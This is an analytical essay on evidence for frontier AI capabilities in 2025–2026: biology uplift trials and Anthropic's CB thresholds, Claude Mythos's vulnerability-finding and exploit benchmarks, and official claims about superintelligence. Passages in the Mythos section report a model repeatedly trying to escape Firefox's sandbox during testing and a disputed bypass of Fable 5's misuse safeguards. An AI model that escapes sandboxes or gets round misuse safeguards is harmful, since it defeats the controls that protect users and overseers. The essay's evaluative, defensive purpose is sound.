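Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, which the 2024 studies had left out. From June to August 2025, around the two-year mark of Amodei's two-to-three-year projection, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The language models included Claude Opus 4, with its safety filters off, and the best ones from Google and OpenAI.

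The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, and people with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible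 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A reader who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should lower their estimate for the doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold increase in novices' success.

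Some findings suggest why the help was limited. Models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial can't establish what later models do. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since models, the tools around them and people's skill in using them have all changed. It also can't establish what a real attacker could do in 2025, because participants had a stocked laboratory and worked on separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or complete a whole project. The results don't show that Anthropic's precaution was a mistake. Participants could choose among several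 companies' models, so the trial didn't test Claude Opus 4 alone, and the plausible range of effects includes a benefit large enough to worry about.

AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biological tasks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This is demonstrated uplift, but only on work that can be done on a computer. A writer who says that AI makes novices four times as likely to build a biological weapon ignores the laboratory work, where the evidence is far weaker. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

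The AI developer Reflection made the reverse error in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). In a small trial, novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection nonetheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The design can't support this conclusion, because the comparison would have come out the same way if both models had helped a great deal and by the same amount. The trial was about marginal risk, and even on that question Reflection could conclude only that it had found no clear difference.

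### Thresholds in autumn 2026

By September 2026 there was also evidence from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity the company had disrupted since December 2025. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described researchers who "used" the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had observed the use and inferred a possible purpose, but the newspaper presented that purpose as fact. The cases are also weak evidence about novices, because the users were trained scientists.

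Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

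Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower threshold. It had "conservatively treated" less capable models as passing, so it did the same with this one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, likewise treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities. Repeating this as "Anthropic found that Claude can help novices make biological weapons" presents an uncertain inference as a demonstrated ability. But the lack of proof doesn't make the risk imaginary, and anyone who claims it does is giving the inference a probability of zero.

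The two to three years in Amodei's projection had passed by then, neither confirming nor refuting it. No published trial has shown a novice using AI to complete all the steps. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against the projection, partly because he had said it would hold if safeguards were missing, and developers have since introduced some.

Anthropic was more definite about the higher threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In its tests, biologists rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave it the top score, which means help equal to a world-leading specialist's. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. With so few raters, a different panel might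 have given different ratings.

One exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with relevant specialists from those without, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is their guess. Anthropic describes no team that tried the task without AI, so the generalists might have come close to the specialists anyway.

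The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy described CB-2 in terms of help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later version requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so "not crossed" may mean different things under the two versions. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already called the judgement about whether the threshold was crossed much less clear than for earlier models.

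Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to companies setting such limits at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used speculative dangers to take over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Anthropic, by comparison, describes the remaining catastrophic risk under CB-1 as "low, but still not negligible". Khlaaf and West mainly fear that speculation will weaken safety standards for military AI, whereas here an unproven danger led a company to add safeguards. Their question about who should decide how much risk is acceptable applies in both cases.

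In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the graders' estimate that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are estimates rather than comparisons with people working unaided. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. For now, Anthropic offers the public the version with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the other version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

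## Claims that outsiders cannot check: Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It considered the model so good at breaking into software that defenders should have it first. The programme page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Everyone else had to judge Anthropic's claim about the model without being able to test it.

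The dispute that followed involved two abilities that people often confused. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could misuse. The other is writing exploits, which are working methods of misusing those flaws. A previously unknown vulnerability is called a zero-day.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it showed

In Anthropic's technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They also reported thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, though they could not be certain that all of them were that serious.

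Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker complete control of a server. The researchers say nobody helped it after the first request.

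They also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, using known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the kernel's flaws from another machine. It could only help someone who already had an account on the computer take full control.

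Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had not been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to produce a different document with the same code. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The hashes let outsiders check that Anthropic had a particular file in April, but Carlini and colleagues concede that the file could be empty.

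### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the *Observer* that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools, according to the institute's list of press coverage. Both omissions matter because a program that reports 10,000 flaws is of little use if 9,900 are not real, and its ability is not new if older tools would have found the other 100. In the one related figure Anthropic had published, its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But this is little evidence of how many of the thousands of remaining findings were real, since the company sent its most severe findings for review first.

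Others objected to the Firefox test because its test program imitated part of the browser but lacked the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, collected this and other criticisms. The objection is right about what the test demonstrated, since an attacker who used one of the 181 exploits on a real Firefox user would still have to get out of the sandbox. It matters less for the comparison between models, because Opus 4.6 was also tested without the sandbox and still almost always failed. Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers break out of a real browser's sandbox. This was its most alarming claim about browsers, but it had the least public evidence because Anthropic withheld the details.

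Newport also argued that the ability was not new. Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, and Newport considered Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on one well-known benchmark, up from its predecessor's 66.6%, solid but incremental progress. The security company AISLE reported that eight existing models, some of them small and cheap, could spot the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. But a reader pointed out below Newport's article that AISLE had shown the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. AISLE itself said in its report that a real search starts from the full code with no hints, so its experiment doesn't show that the small models that recognised the flaw would have found it on their own.

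In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He was right that the secrecy is a problem, but his short post gives no evidence for his claim about how Mythos compares with other models.

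### Tests by people with access

The UK's AI Security Institute published its first results within weeks. On its expert-level challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview also took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected a larger budget to produce better results.

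In May, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview managed 6 of 10, while OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10, the same as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. The equal scores seemed to support the sceptics, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that people had been comparing different versions. Anthropic's partners had used the stronger version since 7 April, so the institute had first tested a weaker model than the one the partners had.

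The better scores in May still came from networks without active defenders. The AI Security Institute wrote that its evidence did not show how such abilities would "translate against defended, real-world systems". Its published tests also used systems that the testers had built to be attacked, so the tests could not confirm that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software.

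Two academic benchmarks published after the announcement provide better evidence about exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and leaves V8's own sandbox switched on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so with two flaws using its own tools. In a browser, this is like taking over a tab rather than the whole computer. On the other benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks by using the intended flaw, against 15 for Opus 4.6, but with security defences switched off. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks. The ExploitBench team then checked the transcripts, so readers don't have to rely on the company alone for the ExploitBench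 result.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some earlier benchmarks did not show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Partners reported far more vulnerabilities after April, but they also had up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

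### What became of the vulnerabilities

Outsiders can check a vulnerability without access to the model that found it. The software's maintainers can reproduce the flaw, and after they fix it, anyone can inspect the repair. This makes claims about software flaws much easier to verify than most claims about withheld models.

Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview, and a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It assigns that rating based on predictable signs, such as certain memory errors, so the rating does not mean that an attacker has a working exploit. An attacker also usually needs several flaws to compromise the browser. The model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by one known method, but failed because Mozilla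 had already blocked it. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but Mozilla credits better techniques for using models as well as better models.

The result for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was much less impressive. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) describes receiving a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug, which left one vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". But other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in curl over the previous months, which left few flaws that were easy to find. Stenberg also had to rely on someone else to run the scan, and he acknowledged that the model might do better on other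 software. His experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little to curl after those tools, but weaker evidence of what it would find in neglected software.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The table compares the November totals with May figures from a copy of the dashboard posted by Openwall (2026) and from Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

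| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real, of those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The May figures for checked findings cover only those the model had rated high or critical, while the November figures cover all severities and include flaws found by other Claude models. They still partly answer Khlaaf's question about false positives. Fewer than one in ten checked findings were false, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. More than 31,000 other candidates had received no review from outside firms. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers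 without that check, so the 94.2% figure does not apply to those reports.

The low number of fixes does not show that the other reported problems are not real, since many maintainers are volunteers and some asked Anthropic to slow down. But a fix is better evidence than a report, because it usually means that someone who knows the software agreed that the problem was real. There is now far more such evidence than at first. In mid-April, the security company VulnCheck could find only 40 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic's researchers, one of them explicitly to Project Glasswing. By November, the findings on the dashboard had 230 such records and 503 security advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

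The model's severity ratings held up less well. In May, reviewers agreed that 62.4% of the findings the model had rated high or critical belonged in that range. Excluding false alarms, the share was 69%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) later looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

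Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger showed 202. He doubted the company's rate of real findings partly because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weak, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits and re-enters a finding. But his complaint about the bookkeeping was reasonable. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering it had counted many duplicates.

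The comparison with other tools that Khlaaf wanted is still patchy. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that four in five of the flaws Mythos flagged were real, but that it found only about one in seven of the known flaws. An older Claude model did better. However, Semgrep sells a competing product, tested only one type of flaw, and scored Mythos differently from the other models. Tenable, another security company, spent more than 500 hours testing the model. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* says that the model's power depended on the software around it and on expert oversight, so a fair comparison of two models has to give both the same software and oversight.

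### The April claims, one by one

| Claim in April | Position by November | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds unknown flaws in heavily tested software | Confirmed | Mozilla and other maintainers fixed them |
| It is far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits | Confirmed | ExploitBench and ExploitGym agree, though some defences were absent |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | Unclear | Spending and techniques changed at the same time |
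| It found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws | Narrowed | Reviewers and maintainers gave many of them lower ratings |
| It can exploit every major operating system and browser | Largely uncheckable | Closed systems such as Windows are outside the dashboard, and a fixed flaw doesn't prove there was an exploit |
| It found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw without help | Partly confirmed | The flaw has a public record, but only Anthropic saw the model at work |
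| People without security training can get working exploits from it | Uncheckable | Anthropic reported anecdotes without the number of attempts |

The last claim is quite plausible even though outsiders cannot check it, because the model carried out long attacks by itself in the institute's tests. But Anthropic's engineers can write software and work with the people who built the model, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do with it. A trial could compare novices who use the model with novices who use other tools, as Hong and colleagues did for biology.

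The claim about thousands of severe flaws could still prove right. In May Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, which gives an estimate of nearly 3,900 severe flaws. The estimate assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked sample. Maintainers may also judge severity more strictly than Anthropic's reviewers.

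### From the announcement to the export order

Some people made much stronger claims than Anthropic did. Newport quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that wide release would let every criminal and terrorist organisation "hack any major infrastructure system". No published test had shown that the model could do this. A later rumour that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, distorted a senator's remarks. The senator had been describing an internal exercise in which the NSA used the model to probe its own classified networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

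On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

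The government did not publish the order at the time. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter required a licence for any export, on the stated ground that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

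The other reported reason was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

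Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how well Fable 5's filters kept the public from using the model to develop exploits. The evidence about Mythos Preview could not settle this, because the exploit benchmarks showed only what a closely related model could do. A powerful model with reliable filters might be safer to release than a weaker one with none. To assess the bypass, outsiders would have needed to know what it let people do and how much of that they could already do with other models.

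Both accounts had gaps. If the bypass exposed only abilities that GPT-5.5 also had, restricting Anthropic alone would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But one tester's minor results do not show how much a skilled intelligence service could have got from the same bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, but their signatures do not show that they had tested the safeguards.

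The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export law clearly covers some transfers of technology, but people normally use these models over the internet while the models stay on the company's computers. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but doubted that it extended to all remote use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some suspected retaliation, because the company had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

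The order also made independent checking harder. Straight Arrow reports that the order cut off the AI Security Institute because the institute is foreign. The institute had been one of the few outside bodies with the access and expertise to test the models, and it lost that access while the two sides argued about how dangerous the models were.

Lawfare reported in October that both models had returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Their return does not show which account of the bypass was right, because the government might have decided that the danger was small, or Anthropic might have fixed a serious problem.

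## How projected abilities enter official language

The June export order concerned existing models, although people disagreed about how dangerous they were. Officials also make claims about abilities that AI systems do not yet have, often relying on what others have told them. Once a president or a government department repeats a company's projection, people can cite it as the institution's own view. In two cases, one in Brussels and one in Washington, outsiders can trace most of the projection's path from its source to the official text.

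### A forecast in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025, in a speech about the EU's next long-term budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, according to the published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025).

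Von der Leyen had been more careful in February. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that "some expect" such models within a year. In May she said "we expect". Both phrases mark the claim as a projection, but a listener who hears "some expect" may wonder who these people are, while "we expect", from the head of the Commission, sounds as if her staff have looked into it.

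The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where the sentence came from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations. They were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies sell AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

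On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The signatories dismissed the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a blog post that reprints part of the letter. They asked her to retract the sentence, evaluate companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

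A Commission spokesperson denied that the sentence was a forecast of human-level AI for 2026. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said it meant only that AI was advancing faster than earlier forecasts had implied. This claim is weaker than the one in the speech and much easier to defend. A LessWrong discussion, *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, had already suggested this reading, that the President now expected faster progress in general. She may well have meant that, but her audience heard a prediction for a specific year.

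Other people strengthened the claim when they repeated it. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which it could do while still falling short for decades. MLex summarized her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and according to the title of the LessWrong discussion, she expected human-level AI.

### What the forecast was for

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU sets its spending years ahead, and she complained that it had allocated 90% of the current budget from the start, with flexibility worth less than 4%. She gave AI as an example of something nobody could have planned for, then went straight on to storms, floods and heatwaves.

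Her argument rests only on the premise that expectations about technology can change a great deal within one budget period. It holds even if the forecast is wrong, so she could have left out "next year" without weakening it. If the expected date really moved from 2050 to 2026 in about five years, that is a good reason to keep some money uncommitted. It is also a reason to doubt the new date, since a forecast that has just moved by 24 years could easily move again.

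Kris Shrishak, who signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, think the damage goes further. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission wrote that the next generation of models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now "surpass humans" in intelligence, and they complain that he offered no evidence. His claim was bolder than von der Leyen's because it was in the present tense.

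Their examples of the cost are weaker. They cite a Commission project to use generative AI, at about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million in payments to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing. But the Commission made the cloud payments between 2020 and 2024, before the speech, and an office chatbot can be worth its price without approaching human reasoning. The EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years is a better example, because how much computing Europe will need depends partly on what future models can do. Governments could build too much if projections of those abilities are too high, or too little if they are too low.

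### Poor grounds, better outcome

Von der Leyen had poor grounds for her claim, whether or not it came true. She named no model, test or trend, and did not explain what she meant by human reasoning. Amodei and Altman could see unreleased models, so their opinions had some value, but all three executives benefited if governments believed them. The Commission could have asked independent researchers what the published results supported and included their answer in the speech.

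The signatories overreached too. In November 2025 they called the sentence "inaccurate", although it was about 2026. They objected that the executives' claims did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Rising scores on mathematics and programming tests were empirical data, though people could reasonably disagree about what they implied.

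The forecast has held up much better than the letter. In 2026, AI proved famous mathematical conjectures and took over simulated company networks without human help, and both tasks require long chains of reasoning. AI has done more than approach "human reasoning" if that means solving hard, well-defined problems, but the record is more mixed if it means good judgement about everything people reason about, as the poor strategic judgement of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests. Still, the forecast was only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and it is hard to find a reasonable meaning of the phrase that would make the forecast wrong.

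This doesn't make the Commission's method a good one. The executives might have made the same statements even if progress had been about to stall, and the Commission would then have been just as confident, but wrong. Still, anyone who gave the executives' forecasts no weight in 2025 should now give them some. The letter's main demand also looks mistaken in hindsight. If von der Leyen had retracted the sentence and gone back to 2050, she would have replaced a badly supported forecast with a worse one. She could instead have named the executives, mentioned their interest and given their date alongside independent forecasters' dates.

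### A new name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that brought a projected ability into the US government's official language by changing the name of the technology. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

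Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new term "an existing term of art". AI developers define it in slightly different ways, but it typically refers to a hypothetical system whose intellect exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites no other consultation. The pages Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Amodei and Huang, two of the Commission's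 three sources.

The White House says the name "Super Intelligence" better captures the technologies' "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Promise and potential concern what AI may become, so this reason is partly a projection. The definition is not, because it covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films appears to qualify. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same statutory definition, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows, so the new name applies to the same set of systems.

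A better definition might still come, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose one for Congress. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal also had to cover possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes. It was due on 28 November, but the White House does not seem to have published one by early December.

Lawyers at Wiley Rein expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, they summarise the speech as covering economic growth, model testing, and the case against new international bodies. None of these topics would define what a system must be able to do to count as superintelligent.

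### Who uses the word

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with his own order, under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

Federal officials have mostly complied, but Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in use on 6 December. The State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their descriptions. Some of these uses are in project names, such as "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", so they are weak evidence of confusion or resistance.

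Congress may adopt its own usage of "SI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use the term only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. His rule would keep the term tied to an ability, though somebody would have to decide what counts as close.

### What the old meaning was for

People need a word for a system that surpasses humans in nearly every field, if only to argue about whether anyone should build it. The table shows how four statements read under the federal definition. The first two are real, and the other two are invented.

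| Statement | With the usual meaning | With the federal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence | Nobody may build a machine that surpasses people | Film recommendations become illegal |
| Alexandr Wang of Meta warns that people may lose control of superintelligence | A future system could be dangerous | Today's software is out of control |
| In a poll, 60% of adults oppose superintelligence | They oppose something that developers might build | They oppose a tool that many of them use |
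| States sign a treaty not to develop superintelligence | They can all keep their present systems | They are all in breach |

No serious reader would take Sanders's proposal as a ban on film recommendations, but it is unclear whether he wants to ban systems such as OpenAI's next model. An opponent could use this ambiguity to accuse him of wanting to ban AI, and a company could use it to claim that it has been selling superintelligence safely for years.

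Careful drafting can prevent much of this. A bill or treaty usually defines its terms, and a court would apply the definition in the bill even if agencies' websites used a different one. Polls are more vulnerable because respondents rarely see a definition. If polls found that 60% of Americans opposed superintelligence in 2025 and 40% did in 2027, pollsters could not tell whether people had changed their minds or had started using the word to mean something else.

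Readers can also misread older texts. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a Future of Life Institute petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, among the signers. The petition concerned a system that did not exist, but someone who learned the federal usage first could easily take it for an attack on AI in general.

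The difference in spelling does little to prevent confusion between Trump's term and the industry's. Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's term is two capitalized words. But the two sound the same, and the headline of her article uses the industry's spelling for Trump's term.

A name can cause a status error even when every statement that uses it is true. If an agency reports that it sorts its mail with Super Intelligence, the report may be accurate under the order's definition, but a reader may still conclude that the government has a machine more intelligent than any human. A reader who knows that Super Intelligence sorts the mail can just as easily make the opposite error, finding warnings about superintelligence silly and failing to notice if a system that deserves the name arrives. As with other umbrella terms, readers can also credit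 everything the name covers with the successes of the strongest models.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the order has misled the public in either direction. It is only two months old, and most people outside the government still say "AI".

### The case for the name

The White House argues that today's frontier systems far exceed what people had in mind when "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that they do more than imitate human thought. The second point is fair, since a model that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove is not copying anyone's proof, and in that one respect "super" is accurate. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term, "super intelligence", "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. But a claim about direction is still a projection, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'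 means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

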